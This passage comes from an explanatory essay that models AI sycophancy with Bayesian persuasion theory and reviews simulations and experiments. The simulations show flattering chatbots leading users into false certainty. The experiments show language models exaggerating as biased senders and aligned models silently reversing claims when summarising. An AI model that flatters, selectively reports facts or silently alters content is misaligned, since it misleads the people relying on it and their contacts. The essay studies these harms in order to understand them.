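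Ordinary preference training seems closer to this unobserved case. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt, and how much she believes praise doesn't change while she chooses. The comparison therefore doesn't penalize an answer for making praise less believable in future. If a developer compared whole versions of a model over several months, users might have time to learn how reliable each version's praise was, which would be closer to the case where people know the rule.

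A person who trusts the model completely is even worse off. Suppose the developer's policy is honest, and she takes every message as if it came straight from the policy. The model outputs "sound" every time, so she is always certain that the plan is sound. If only 30% of plans are sound, her expected squared error is 0.70, compared with 0.21 if she had never asked.

A developer that foresaw this could only weaken its own vocabulary. If the most favourable report in its policy would leave a trusting person at belief $b$, and the model always sends that report, her expected squared error is

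$$0.3(1-b)^2+0.7b^2$$

This is lowest at $b=0.3$, her prior. For a completely trusting person, then, the developer's best policy is to report nothing at all.

People may be somewhere between the two extremes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann model an AI that sees a noisy signal and shifts its message toward what each user already leans toward. Users who know the average size of the shift subtract it, so two users with opposite leanings end up closer together on average. Users who underestimate the shift mistake part of the flattery for evidence. If $\Delta\mu$ is the initial gap between the two users' views, $w$ is the weight they give to the AI's signal, $\bar\beta$ is the average shift and $\hat\beta$ is the shift they expect, the model implies that advice changes the gap on average by

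$$w\left[2(\bar\beta-\hat\beta)-\Delta\mu\right]$$

They move further apart only if each underestimates the shift by more than half of the initial gap. People can correct this kind of sycophancy more easily than a garbling, because someone who knows the size of a shift can subtract it and recover the signal. With a garbling, the café owner can know that a model hides 3/7 of flaws and still not know whether it hid hers.

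### A model that follows the policy some of the time

The models so far have flattered by calculation. A real one may simply follow its developer's policy in most conversations and flatter in the rest. Suppose half of all plans are sound and the policy is honest. The model follows it with probability $c$ and otherwise praises the plan regardless. The person knows $c$ but can't tell which kind of answer she has received. All of the sound plans receive praise, along with a share $1-c$ of the flawed ones, so her belief after praise is

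$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-c)}=\frac{1}{2-c}$$

If she needs 75% confidence to sign the lease, praise is enough only when $c$ is at least 2/3.

| Compliance, $c$ | Praise appears | Belief after praise | She signs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | after praise | 0 |
| 0.9 | 55% | 91% | after praise | 0.045 |
| 2/3 | 67% | 75% | after praise | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | never | 0.167 |
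| 0 | 100% | 50% | never | 0.250 |

The reports become gradually less informative as compliance falls, but her behaviour changes abruptly. At $c=2/3$ she signs two times out of three, and just below that level she never signs.

For a prior $p$ and a required confidence $t$ above it, the same calculation gives a minimum compliance of

$$c=1-\frac{p\,(1-t)}{(1-p)\,t}$$

The café owner who starts at 60% confidence and needs 70% can rely on praise from a model that discloses flaws only 36% of the time. Someone who starts at 30% and needs 75% requires a model that discloses them 86% of the time. A calculating flatterer whose rule was visible would hide flaws right up to this limit, because if it hid any more, it would lose all the approval that praise earns.

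The number that matters here is the share of flawed plans that the model reports as flawed, which OpenAI's overall compliance scores don't measure.

Lipnowski and colleagues use the same figures in an example about a central bank. A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible, and the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the economy is good. The firm will make a large investment (2 units) if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is bad, and a small one (1 unit) in between. The leader publicly commissions a report from the central bank. With some probability the bank publishes the report as commissioned, and otherwise the leader secretly chooses what the report says.

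If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a blurred report that leaves the firm at either 25% or 75%. Investment averages 1.5 units, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report.

If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the blurred report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment. The leader has to admit more bad news to keep the good news believable, and does best by commissioning a completely accurate report. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this effect productive mistrust.

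Below two-thirds, even a completely accurate report can't bring the firm to 75%. Bad news would still reduce investment, so the leader's best choice is to reveal nothing. Average investment drops from 4/3 to 1, and the firm's profit falls back to 1/4.

Unlike the leader, who both commissions the report and interferes with it, an honest developer only writes the policy. It already asks for complete accuracy, so it can't demand more when compliance falls. But it also has no reason to stop disclosing when compliance drops below two-thirds. In the example, a report of "flawed" is still completely reliable, because the model never invents flaws. At $c=0.5$, half of the people with flawed plans still receive that report, and it is useful to someone who would otherwise have opened a small version of the café. A developer that profited from optimism would act more like the leader, becoming more honest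 as trust fell and then ceasing to disclose anything.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the speaker benefits from commitment, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which a slight loss of credibility causes a sudden drop in the speaker's payoff. But such drops almost never begin at full credibility, so a developer whose model very rarely breaks the policy should usually lose little. Low compliance may also be better than none. Lipnowski and colleagues cite Min's (2021) finding that in Crawford and Sobel's standard example, both sides gain if the speaker has some chance of being bound by its policy.

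### Adding a cautious model after the flatterer

A single model can't benefit the developer, but another one placed after it can undo some of the damage. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which the listener's belief starts at 50% and the sender wants to reveal everything. An intermediary working alone would mix some of the good news into the bad, leaving the listener's belief at 25% two-thirds of the time and at 100% the rest of the time.

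If a further intermediary speaks last and earns nothing when the listener is at 25%, it would garble the mixed message further, which would leave the earlier intermediary with less than it gets from full disclosure. The earlier one therefore passes everything on. The last one does too, because full disclosure gives it its highest payoff. The listener then learns the whole truth, even though each intermediary would garble in other circumstances.

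Mahzoon's results give a version of this for the café owner who starts at 30% and approves, and signs, at 50%. Suppose a cautious model speaks after the flatterer. It can only pass on or blur what the flatterer tells it, and it wants her to sign only if the chance of success is at least 80%. If the flatterer's praise is worth just 50%, the cautious model will blur it together with the criticism. The owner then stays at 30% and doesn't sign, and the flatterer earns nothing. The flatterer does better by making its praise worth 80%:

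$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}=0.8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx0.11$$

It now hides about 11% of the flaws instead of 43%, and the owner's expected squared error falls from 0.15 to 0.06. The flatterer would have to be even more accurate if the model were even more cautious.

The cautious model has to come last. If it spoke before the flatterer, the flatterer would dilute any praise it received to 50%. The cautious model would rather she heard nothing than sign at 50%, so it would pass nothing on. Mahzoon compares the last intermediary to a vice president, and shows that a president choosing one would pick someone whose preferences everyone lower down has to respect. In the previous section, by contrast, the order of the intermediaries made no difference unless somebody randomised.

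Kuang, Lien and Zheng (2023), in a paper also called *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, identify two natural strategies for a speaker in such chains: persuading the next intermediary up, or persuading the intermediary who is hardest to persuade. The cautious model is both, so the flatterer has the simple task of persuading that one model.

None of this helps the person who starts at 70%. The flatterer gets her approval by passing nothing on, and the cautious model can't repeat a warning it never received. (If it read the plan itself, it would be a separate source of information, not just an intermediary.) The method also fails if the cautious model's developer trained it on the same thumbs-ups, because that training would give it no incentive to withhold weak praise.

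Longer chains can also require more elaborate policies. In another of Arieli and colleagues' examples, the facts are again either "sound" or "flawed", but the best policy uses three reports, which leave the listener 0%, 50% or 100% sure that the facts are sound. With only two reports, the sender can do no better than if it revealed nothing. Arieli and colleagues don't know whether a finite number of reports is always enough, even when there are two intermediaries and the facts can only be sound or flawed.

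### When an intermediary helps the person

An intermediary that hurts the developer may still help the person if the developer prefers to be vague. Arieli and colleagues give an example in which a sender faces a listener whose belief is at 50% and would like to move it to either 20% or 80%. The intermediary would garble those reports, so the sender does best by moving the belief to about 14% or 80% instead. The sender's payoff falls, but the listener learns more, and his expected squared error drops from 0.16 to about 0.14.

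Kosenko (2020) also found that the sender never benefits from mediation but that the receiver might. The receiver gains when the mediator prefers more disclosure than the sender does, but less than full disclosure. In Arieli and colleagues' version of the game, a mediator that completely shares the receiver's interests doesn't help the receiver, because it would pass on whatever it received and the sender could be as vague as before. A mediator that is willing to withhold weak reports can make the sender offer stronger ones, as the cautious model did with the flatterer.

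Arieli and colleagues point out that in Kosenko's own game, the mediator instead chooses its rule at the same time as the sender, without seeing the sender's policy. There is then always an equilibrium in which no information reaches the receiver, because neither the sender nor the mediator has a reason to be informative if the other isn't.

A sycophantic model could meet Kosenko's condition only if its developer wanted people to know even less than the model wanted them to know. One example might be a company that sells café franchises through a chatbot and would prefer not to disclose how many fail.

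All of these intermediaries know only what the sender tells them, whereas a chatbot reads the café plan and may notice something that the developer's policy doesn't cover. Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023), in *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, study a game in which the intermediary has private information of this kind. They find that this information can't make the receiver better off when the sender communicates it. When the intermediary communicates it, the receiver gains only if the information has a positive "autarky value", a measure of accuracy that they propose.

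## A simulated rational person talking to a flattering chatbot

The economic models so far follow a single report, but people usually exchange many messages with a chatbot, and each message can shape the next reply. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to explain "delusional spiraling", in which someone becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief after long chats with a chatbot. For example, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

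The title says that even a perfectly rational person is at risk, but how much risk they face depends on what they know about the chatbot.

### The rules of the simulation

The person is unsure about a yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues use the safety of vaccines as their example, but the café plan works just as well. Suppose the plan is flawed, and the owner starts out 50% confident that it is sound. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

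1. The owner states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% confident that the plan is sound, she calls it sound 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately finds two facts about the plan. Each fact is favourable with probability 3/5 if the plan is sound and 2/5 if it is flawed.
3. The chatbot reports one fact, which may or may not be true.
4. The owner updates her belief by Bayes' rule, using her own understanding of how the chatbot chooses its replies.

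The sycophancy rate, $\pi$, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply is the one that would most increase a trusting person's confidence in the opinion she has just stated. A fabricating chatbot can invent a fact, while a factual one must choose between the two real facts.

The chatbot flatters the owner's stated opinion, as in Prendergast's theory, rather than reassuring her about her plan. It does not steer her toward a particular conclusion, so if she says she has doubts, it supports them.

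Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. They counted how many people ever became 99% confident of the falsehood. They chose the settings to be plausible and report that other values give the same broad pattern. As a rough guide, they suggest a sycophancy rate of 50 to 70% for real chatbots, based on SycEval's pushback tests.

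### How a true fact misleads

Suppose the owner says she thinks the plan is sound. The chatbot has found that customers like the branding and that the plan needs a third of them to subscribe. A factual sycophant tells her only about the branding.

A naive owner thinks the chatbot picked this fact at random. A favourable fact is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the plan is sound, so her confidence rises from 50% to 60%.

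But a fully sycophantic chatbot mentions a favourable fact whenever it has at least one. The probability of that is $1-(2/5)^2=0.84$ for a sound plan and $1-(3/5)^2=0.64$ for a flawed one. The right conclusion is therefore

$$\frac{0.84}{0.84+0.64}\approx57\%$$

The naive owner also learns too little from criticism. If the chatbot reports an unfavourable fact after she has called the plan sound, both facts must have been unfavourable. Her confidence should then fall to 31%, but she lowers it only to 40%.

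Since the plan is flawed, she hears a favourable fact 64% of the time and an unfavourable one 36%. Her average confidence after the reply is 53%, so true facts have moved her away from the truth. An owner who knew the rule would average 47%, slightly better than the 48% she would get from a fact picked at random. In this round, then, the selection harms her only if she mistakes a chosen fact for a random one.

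*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the same diagnosis for a chatbot that generates examples to fit the person's hypothesis. A rational person who assumes the examples come from the real world will be misled even if she has no confirmation bias herself.

### Naive people

Over many rounds these errors can feed on themselves. Let $b$ be the naive owner's current confidence that the flawed plan is sound. The probability that the next reply is favourable is

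$$0.4(1-\pi)+\pi b$$

with a fabricating chatbot, and

$$0.4(1-\pi)+\pi\,[0.64\,b+0.16(1-b)]$$

with a factual one. In both cases, the more confident she is, the more support she gets.

Each favourable reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. She passes 99% once she has heard 12 more favourable replies than unfavourable ones. From these rules one can calculate how many naive people would eventually get there if the conversation never ended:

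| Sycophancy rate | Fabricating chatbot | Factual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

The simulated rates can be somewhat lower because the conversations stop after 100 rounds, but the pattern is the same. Chandra and colleagues found that a fabricating chatbot caused significantly more false certainty at every sycophancy rate above zero. The rate of false certainty reached one half when every reply was sycophantic. At that point the replies contain no information about the plan. The chatbot amplifies whatever the owner says early on, and an owner whose first stated opinion is false ends up certain of it about three times in four.

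Measured by squared error, asking the chatbot is worse than not asking. Someone who stays at 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25. If half of the people who ask become certain of the truth and half become certain of the falsehood, the average error is about 0.5.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that replaces some of its replies with random claims, to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of unreliability. This chatbot misled naive people too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate. By the arithmetic above, a chatbot that always replied at random would make about 23% of naive people falsely certain within 100 rounds. Random errors don't depend on the person's opinion, so they don't build on each other the way sycophantic replies do.

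Making the chatbot factual helped naive people considerably, though sycophancy still raised the rate of false certainty, even at $\pi=0.1$. The size of this benefit depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from, a setting Chandra and colleagues chose for convenience. With ten facts, it could find a favourable one about a flawed plan more than 99% of the time. A factual sycophant with many facts to choose from could therefore do nearly as much damage to a naive person as one that makes things up.

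### People who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed person, who knows both reply rules but not the sycophancy rate. At the start she considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply she updates her beliefs about the plan and about the chatbot together.

False certainty became much rarer. It was significantly more common with a fabricating chatbot than with an impartial one only at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 upward. When the chatbot flattered most of the time, informed people noticed and discounted its replies. Their beliefs stayed close to 50%, so they were protected from the falsehood but learned very little.

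Middling sycophancy is the most dangerous, perhaps because its agreement rate can match an honest chatbot's. An impartial chatbot's fact supports a correct opinion 60% of the time. A fabricating chatbot's reply supports a false opinion with probability $0.4+0.6\pi$, which is also 60% when $\pi=1/3$. So an owner who keeps calling a flawed plan sound can get as much support from a mildly sycophantic chatbot as she would from an honest one if she were right. At $\pi=0.9$ the support rises to 94%, more than any honest chatbot would give her. Even the mild sycophant usually fails to mislead her, because she sometimes voices the opposite opinion and the replies to it reveal the flattery.

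The factual sycophant is harder to detect. It supports a false opinion with probability $0.4+0.24\pi$, which is only 64% even when every reply is sycophantic. That is close to how often an honest chatbot supports a correct opinion. Chandra and colleagues suspected that sycophancy leaves fainter statistical traces in selected facts than in invented ones. In their simulation, informed people's false certainty kept rising with the factual chatbot's sycophancy rate, and at rates of 0.2 and above it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. The factual chatbot misled informed people more than the fabricating one did, while the reverse was true for naive people.

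Random claims were also less dangerous to informed people than sycophantic ones, except when at least 80% of replies were random. Unlike random inventions, sycophantic ones are detectable because they follow the person's opinion.

### The 1-in-99 limit

There is a limit to how often an informed person can become certain of something false. Suppose she correctly assumes that half of all plans are sound and that the sycophancy rates of the chatbots she might meet are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In some conversations, she will at some point become 99% confident that the plan is sound. Because she understands the chatbot and updates correctly, the plan is sound in at least 99% of those conversations, which means at least 99 sound plans for every flawed one. Sound and flawed plans are equally common, so even if she became this confident in every sound plan, she could do so for at most one in 99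 flawed plans.

More generally, if she starts with confidence $p$ in the falsehood and the threshold is $t$, then

$$P(\text{she ever reaches }t\mid\text{it is false})\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $t=0.99$, the right-hand side is 1/99, or about 1%. The limit holds however long the conversation lasts and however cleverly the chatbot flatters her, as long as her model of the chatbot is correct.

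The naive person's rate of 50% is about fifty times this limit. She follows Bayes' rule, but she starts from the false assumption that the chatbot never flatters, which accounts for most of her high rate. When the chatbot is impartial, her assumption is correct and her rate is 0.8%, just below the limit.

Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation and found that fewer than 0.2% of informed people facing a fabricating chatbot were certain of the falsehood, whatever the sycophancy rate. He stopped after 50 rounds and counted only those who were certain at the end, so his figure should be lower than one that includes everyone who was ever certain. His naive people behaved as expected, with 44.5% falsely certain at $\pi=0.8$.

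The limit applies to the average over sycophancy rates, so it is consistent with the finding that some rates are worse than others. If false certainty occurred only at rates between 0.1 and 0.5, which is 40% of the range, it could affect up to 2.5% of informed people there. The limit also doesn't protect a person whose expectations don't match the chatbots she uses. If every chatbot on the market has the same sycophancy rate, it doesn't help her that she would do better at other rates. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, likewise, an AI that flatters more than average misleads even a user who knows the average.

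Chandra and colleagues compare their informed person to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who convicts too many defendants despite knowing the prosecutor's strategy. The comparison is sound, but the judge is much easier to mislead because he convicts at 50% confidence. If he required 99% confidence, the prosecutor could get at most 0.4% of innocent defendants convicted, instead of 3/7 of them.

So the title's phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" is true in a narrower sense than it suggests. A fully informed rational person will rarely become certain of a falsehood, with or without sycophancy. She is much more vulnerable when she acts on moderate confidence. The café owner who starts out 60% confident in her plan and signs the lease at 70% could sign for up to 64% of flawed plans, the same figure as in the earlier compliance calculation.

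Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". They are right about scale, but even an impartial chatbot in their simulation would make about 0.7% of naive people falsely certain within 100 rounds. That is seven million people in a billion, and only the excess over that number can be attributed to sycophancy.

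Real people may be closer to the naive person than to the informed one, or may not fit either. Torres suspected that his chatbot was flattering him and carried on anyway. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* says the biggest caveat is that the simulation is far from real conditions, since it reduces complicated beliefs to a yes-or-no question. The headline overstates the method, because Chandra and colleagues ran simulations and didn't prove a theorem.

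### What the person passes on to others

Konigsberg was mainly interested in the people the user talks to afterward. In his version, the person spends 50 rounds with the chatbot and then ten with a friend who has never used it. In each round with the friend, the person makes up a fact that fits her current belief, and the friend treats it as honest new evidence. Konigsberg measures "contagion" as how much lower the friend's average confidence in the truth is than it would be if the person had used an impartial chatbot.

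With a fabricating chatbot at $\pi=1$, contagion was 11.4 percentage points for naive people and 9.8 for informed ones. At $\pi=0.8$, the figures were 9.8 and 9.4. Konigsberg concludes that informed people protect themselves but not their friends. He suggests that an informed person's moderate, reasonable-sounding opinions are harder for a friend to discount than a naive person's confident errors.

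The simulation doesn't support that explanation, because the friend never discounts anybody. A simpler explanation is that the measure counts missing information as contagion. If the friend talks to someone who is certain of the truth, her confidence in it rises from 50% to an average of 65% over ten rounds, but if she talks to someone who has learned nothing and is still at 50%, it stays at 50% on average. By Konigsberg's measure, someone who had never used a chatbot would therefore be highly contagious.

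The two groups look alike because of the same arithmetic. When every reply is sycophantic, about half of the naive people are certain of the truth and half of the falsehood, so their friends average 65% and 35% confidence in the truth, or 50% overall. Informed people stay near 50%, and so do their friends. The averages match, although only the naive people have spread a false belief. Sycophancy harms third parties in both cases, but with informed people the harm is mainly that their friends miss useful news.

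Making the chatbot factual cut contagion from naive people by about 85%, to 1.6 points at $\pi=1$. When the chatbot was factual and the person was informed, Konigsberg couldn't distinguish contagion from zero. This is compatible with Chandra and colleagues' finding that the factual chatbot is the more dangerous one for informed people. A factual sycophant keeps supplying real evidence, so informed people can go on learning from it. More of them become confident, mostly of the truth but occasionally of the falsehood.

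Other extensions drop the ideal reasoner. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe a belief that changes continuously. If $H$ is the log-odds of the false belief and the person has no initial leaning, it follows

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-2r\sinh H$$

where $r$ is how strongly the person drifts back toward being undecided. The gain $a$ is the chatbot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her liking for flattery. If $a$ is below $2r$, she returns to 50%. Above $2r$, the slightest leaning grows until it sustains itself. With $r=0.5$ and $a=1.5$, for instance, she settles at about 84% confidence in one answer or the other. A factual sycophant that chooses its sources to suit her simply adds to the gain.

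This gives a sharp threshold, whereas Chandra and colleagues found a gradual rise. But this model defines an informed person as someone on whom flattery has almost no effect, so it can't test whether being informed is enough. Ghosh and colleagues also propose starting several separate conversations while undecided, leaning a slightly different way in each, to check whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence.

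The same researchers added social contacts in *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026). A few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth can correct a false belief across a whole network. If the teachers themselves start out sufficiently convinced of the falsehood, a few who change their minds quickly work better than many who change slowly. The model assumes that teachers ignore everyone else's opinions and move steadily toward the truth, and it doesn't show how to find such people.

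### The missing developer

Chandra and colleagues do not simulate a developer with its own policy. The facts arrive at random, and the chatbot either picks one impartially or flatters. The impartial rule is the closest thing to a disclosure policy, and if we treat it as one, $1-\pi$ corresponds to the compliance rate in the previous section. It is a rather poor policy, because it discards one of the two facts in every round. If a developer required a factual chatbot to report both, the chatbot could not choose which one to present.

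The simulation also takes the sycophancy rate as a fixed input, so it can't show how training on approval would change that rate. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Paul Gallacher in which sycophancy responds to the user's satisfaction. This feedback loop speeds up the spiral and can produce sycophancy that no one built in.

The company in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* sets a reporting policy. It wants its model to look as reliable in the user's subject as it advertises, and truthful reporting is never its best policy, however users check its answers. If users check at a constant rate, the company does best by exaggerating, which pushes answers away from what the user believes. Flattery benefits the company when users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. A person who double-checks only the bad news about her café would therefore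 give the company a reason to send her less bad news.

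## Language models given a stake in the answer

In most of these theories, a speaker with a stake in the answer works out which reports serve it best. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game to test whether they do this. The models revealed far more than the theory predicts and exaggerated in a way that a reader could easily undo.

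### The game and its instructions

Each prompt gave the model a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, to six decimal places, and a bias $b$. As in the earlier café example, a receiver acting on the model's message would do best to choose $\theta$, while the model would do best if the receiver chose $\theta+b$. The model then wrote one short message without explaining it. The researchers used a statistical decoder instead of human readers. It learned from the messages and the true numbers how best to guess $\theta$.

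The study's preregistered plan covered four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The study later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. It collected 39,569 messages in total. The pooled figures exclude Llama because 16% of its messages broke the required format.

The prompts came in five versions:

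- The neutral version gave the rules and asked for a message.
- The payoff version told the model to maximise its own payoff.
- The honesty version called the model an advisor and said that accurate and honest communication was important.
- The hint version gave the number of ranges in the most informative equilibrium.
- The control version gave a number two higher, which no equilibrium can have.

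### The true number plus the bias

The table shows informativeness under the first three versions, measured by mutual information as a share of its maximum.

| Bias | Models | Most informative equilibrium | Ranges in that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 2 |

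In equilibrium, a sender with a bias $b$ of 0.12 can reveal only whether $\theta$ is above or below 0.26. The models typically wrote $\theta+b$ instead, so a model that saw 0.50 would write 0.62, and anyone who knew the bias could subtract it to recover $\theta$. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of messages were within 0.002 of $\theta+b$.

Stressing payoffs or honesty had a negligible effect on informativeness. But this measure doesn't distinguish an honest "0.50" from an exaggerated "0.62", because an informed reader can recover the truth from either.

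Informativeness fell as the bias grew. Some loss is unavoidable if a model never reports a number above 1, since with a bias of 0.12 it must then give the same report for every $\theta$ above 0.88. But this limit alone would lower informativeness only to about 0.96, so the models' exaggeration was probably also less regular at higher biases.

The models would have lost more by playing the equilibrium. The decoder learns what each message means, so a model that reveals everything gets an action of $\theta$ and loses $b^2$. At the highest bias, that is 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 if the model used the two equilibrium ranges. If the reader had believed every number, a model could have written $\theta+b$ and lost almost nothing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore note that their experiment doesn't show what models would do if being vague reduced their loss.

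People also reveal more than the theory predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which human senders did so even in one-shot games and receivers trusted biased messages too much.

### What the hints changed

When the prompt gave the correct number of ranges, the reasoning models often switched to the equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84 to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%, and the other two reasoning models in 20 to 64%. The four older models almost never did so. At a bias of 0.01, the reasoning models' informativeness fell to between 0.523 and 0.572, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. This hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

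The control version put an impossible number in the hint to test whether the models were working out the equilibrium or just following the hint. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the number and named a range from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 often produced labels such as "Interval 9" to match the number in the prompt, so it could have succeeded with the correct hint either by calculating the equilibrium or by recalling a standard formula.

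The reasoning models could state both sides' preferred actions in 41 of 45 checks, yet none adopted the equilibrium without a hint. Misunderstanding the payoffs therefore doesn't explain their behaviour.

The hint version also exposed an error in the original decoder, which read "Interval 7" as the number 7. Because it misread the format, the decoder missed much of the information in GPT-5.5's reports, in one case scoring their informativeness at 0.170 when the corrected decoder gave 0.540.

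### Passing on facts without a stake

A chain of models can lose information even if none of them is biased. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured this by passing briefs of twelve invented facts through six successive rewrites. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61 to 82%, depending on the format. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway through the weaker model's chains, the error survived to the end in 83 to 100% of them, again depending on the format.

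Information can also be lost because of the kind of message sent. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one model is told which of two connectors a customer ordered and another is told which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that the two match, both correctly give 50%, and neither gets any new information. In a broader test of this kind, combining such probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying facts gave it in all 60. A chatbot that gives the café owner only an overall verdict could lose information in the same way. If it mentions the subscription assumption, she can combine that with what she knows about her customers.

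Agreeableness seems to do little harm when two models share a goal. In *MT-PINGEVAL*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) gave two models different positions from the same chess game and asked them to work out which position came first. An AI judge found sycophancy in 16 to 20% of the conversations, mostly models accepting a false or unsupported premise. In one exchange, a model apologised for a statement and then repeated it.

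The researchers then looked at cases where one model proposed an answer before committing to it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted such a proposal, the answer was correct 95% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the model's answers overall. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 90% and 83.4%. The models accepted wrong proposals at chance rates or higher, but this didn't significantly reduce their success. The partners in this game had no feelings to protect and gave no ratings, so the results are little evidence of how agreeable the models would be toward a person who dislikes being corrected.

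### Relays that change the message

There seems to be no published experiment in which an approval-trained model relays a developer's message to a human reader. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluated models as go-betweens for senders and recipients, and found gaps in how faithfully they captured information and answered questions about it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of bias. It asked models to summarise paired documents that were identical except that one asserted an accepted claim and the other asserted its opposite.

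Every aligned model summarised the disputed version less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap grew most during direct preference optimisation, a method related to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On safety-related documents, this stage cut one 70-billion-parameter model's share of faithful summaries from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that openly hedged rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

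These models weren't being sycophantic toward a reader, and there can be good reasons not to repeat dangerous claims. But a reader can discount a visible hedge, and can't tell a silent reversal from a faithful summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also often unfaithful to such documents, but mostly by refusing the task, so the reader at least knows that something is missing.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user eliminated the tendency to favour sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. The user has to know to make that request. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' own values can silently shape their answers, and one of its tests concerns a job offer in which the model's maker has a stake.

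### Does it matter that models don't play equilibrium strategies?

If models don't play the equilibrium in a simple game, the limits that Crawford and Sobel derived may not apply to chatbots. The experiment supports this objection, because it shows that a prompted model with a known bias can convey much more than the theory allows.

However, the prompt only described a payoff, and nothing happened to the model when it earned more or less. Training makes higher-scoring answers more common, so it can produce behaviour that looks strategic without the model working out a strategy. What a model learns also depends on the audience it trains against. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to persuade simulated courts. Models trained against courts with varied ways of updating their beliefs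 shifted beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian courts.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proves that truthful answers earn a higher reward than sycophantic ones under its scoring rule, but notes that this doesn't establish what the training process converges to.

For a model trained on ratings, a better starting point than equilibrium may be a rater who takes each report at face value. Consider again the model that gives weight $L$ to pleasing the café owner and $1-L$ to accuracy. If she invests whatever share it names, its best report is

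$$\min\left(\theta+\frac{L}{2(1-L)},\;1\right)$$

This is the true number plus a constant shift, until the report reaches the top of the scale. The table gives the expected squared error for a person who knows the shift and for one who trusts the reported number. It also gives the error in the best equilibrium when the model knows $\theta$ exactly.

| Weight on pleasing, $L$ | Shift | Person knows the shift | Person trusts the number | Equilibrium |
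|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 or more | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

At $L=1/3$, equilibrium communication has already collapsed, but an informed person can still recover almost everything from a model that simply exaggerates. From $L=2/3$ upward, that model names 1 for every plan. Communication therefore collapses even without equilibrium play, but at a higher $L$. Well before $L=2/3$, a trusting person is already worse off than someone who ignores the model.

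### A shift or a merger

After a constant shift, different plans still get different reports. A merger, like the garblings described earlier, gives good and bad plans the same report, and nobody can recover the difference from that report. Even a shift is hard to correct if it varies. Suppose a model adds 0.12 half the time and nothing otherwise. Away from the ends of the scale, someone who subtracts the average shift of 0.06 is still off by 0.06 every time.

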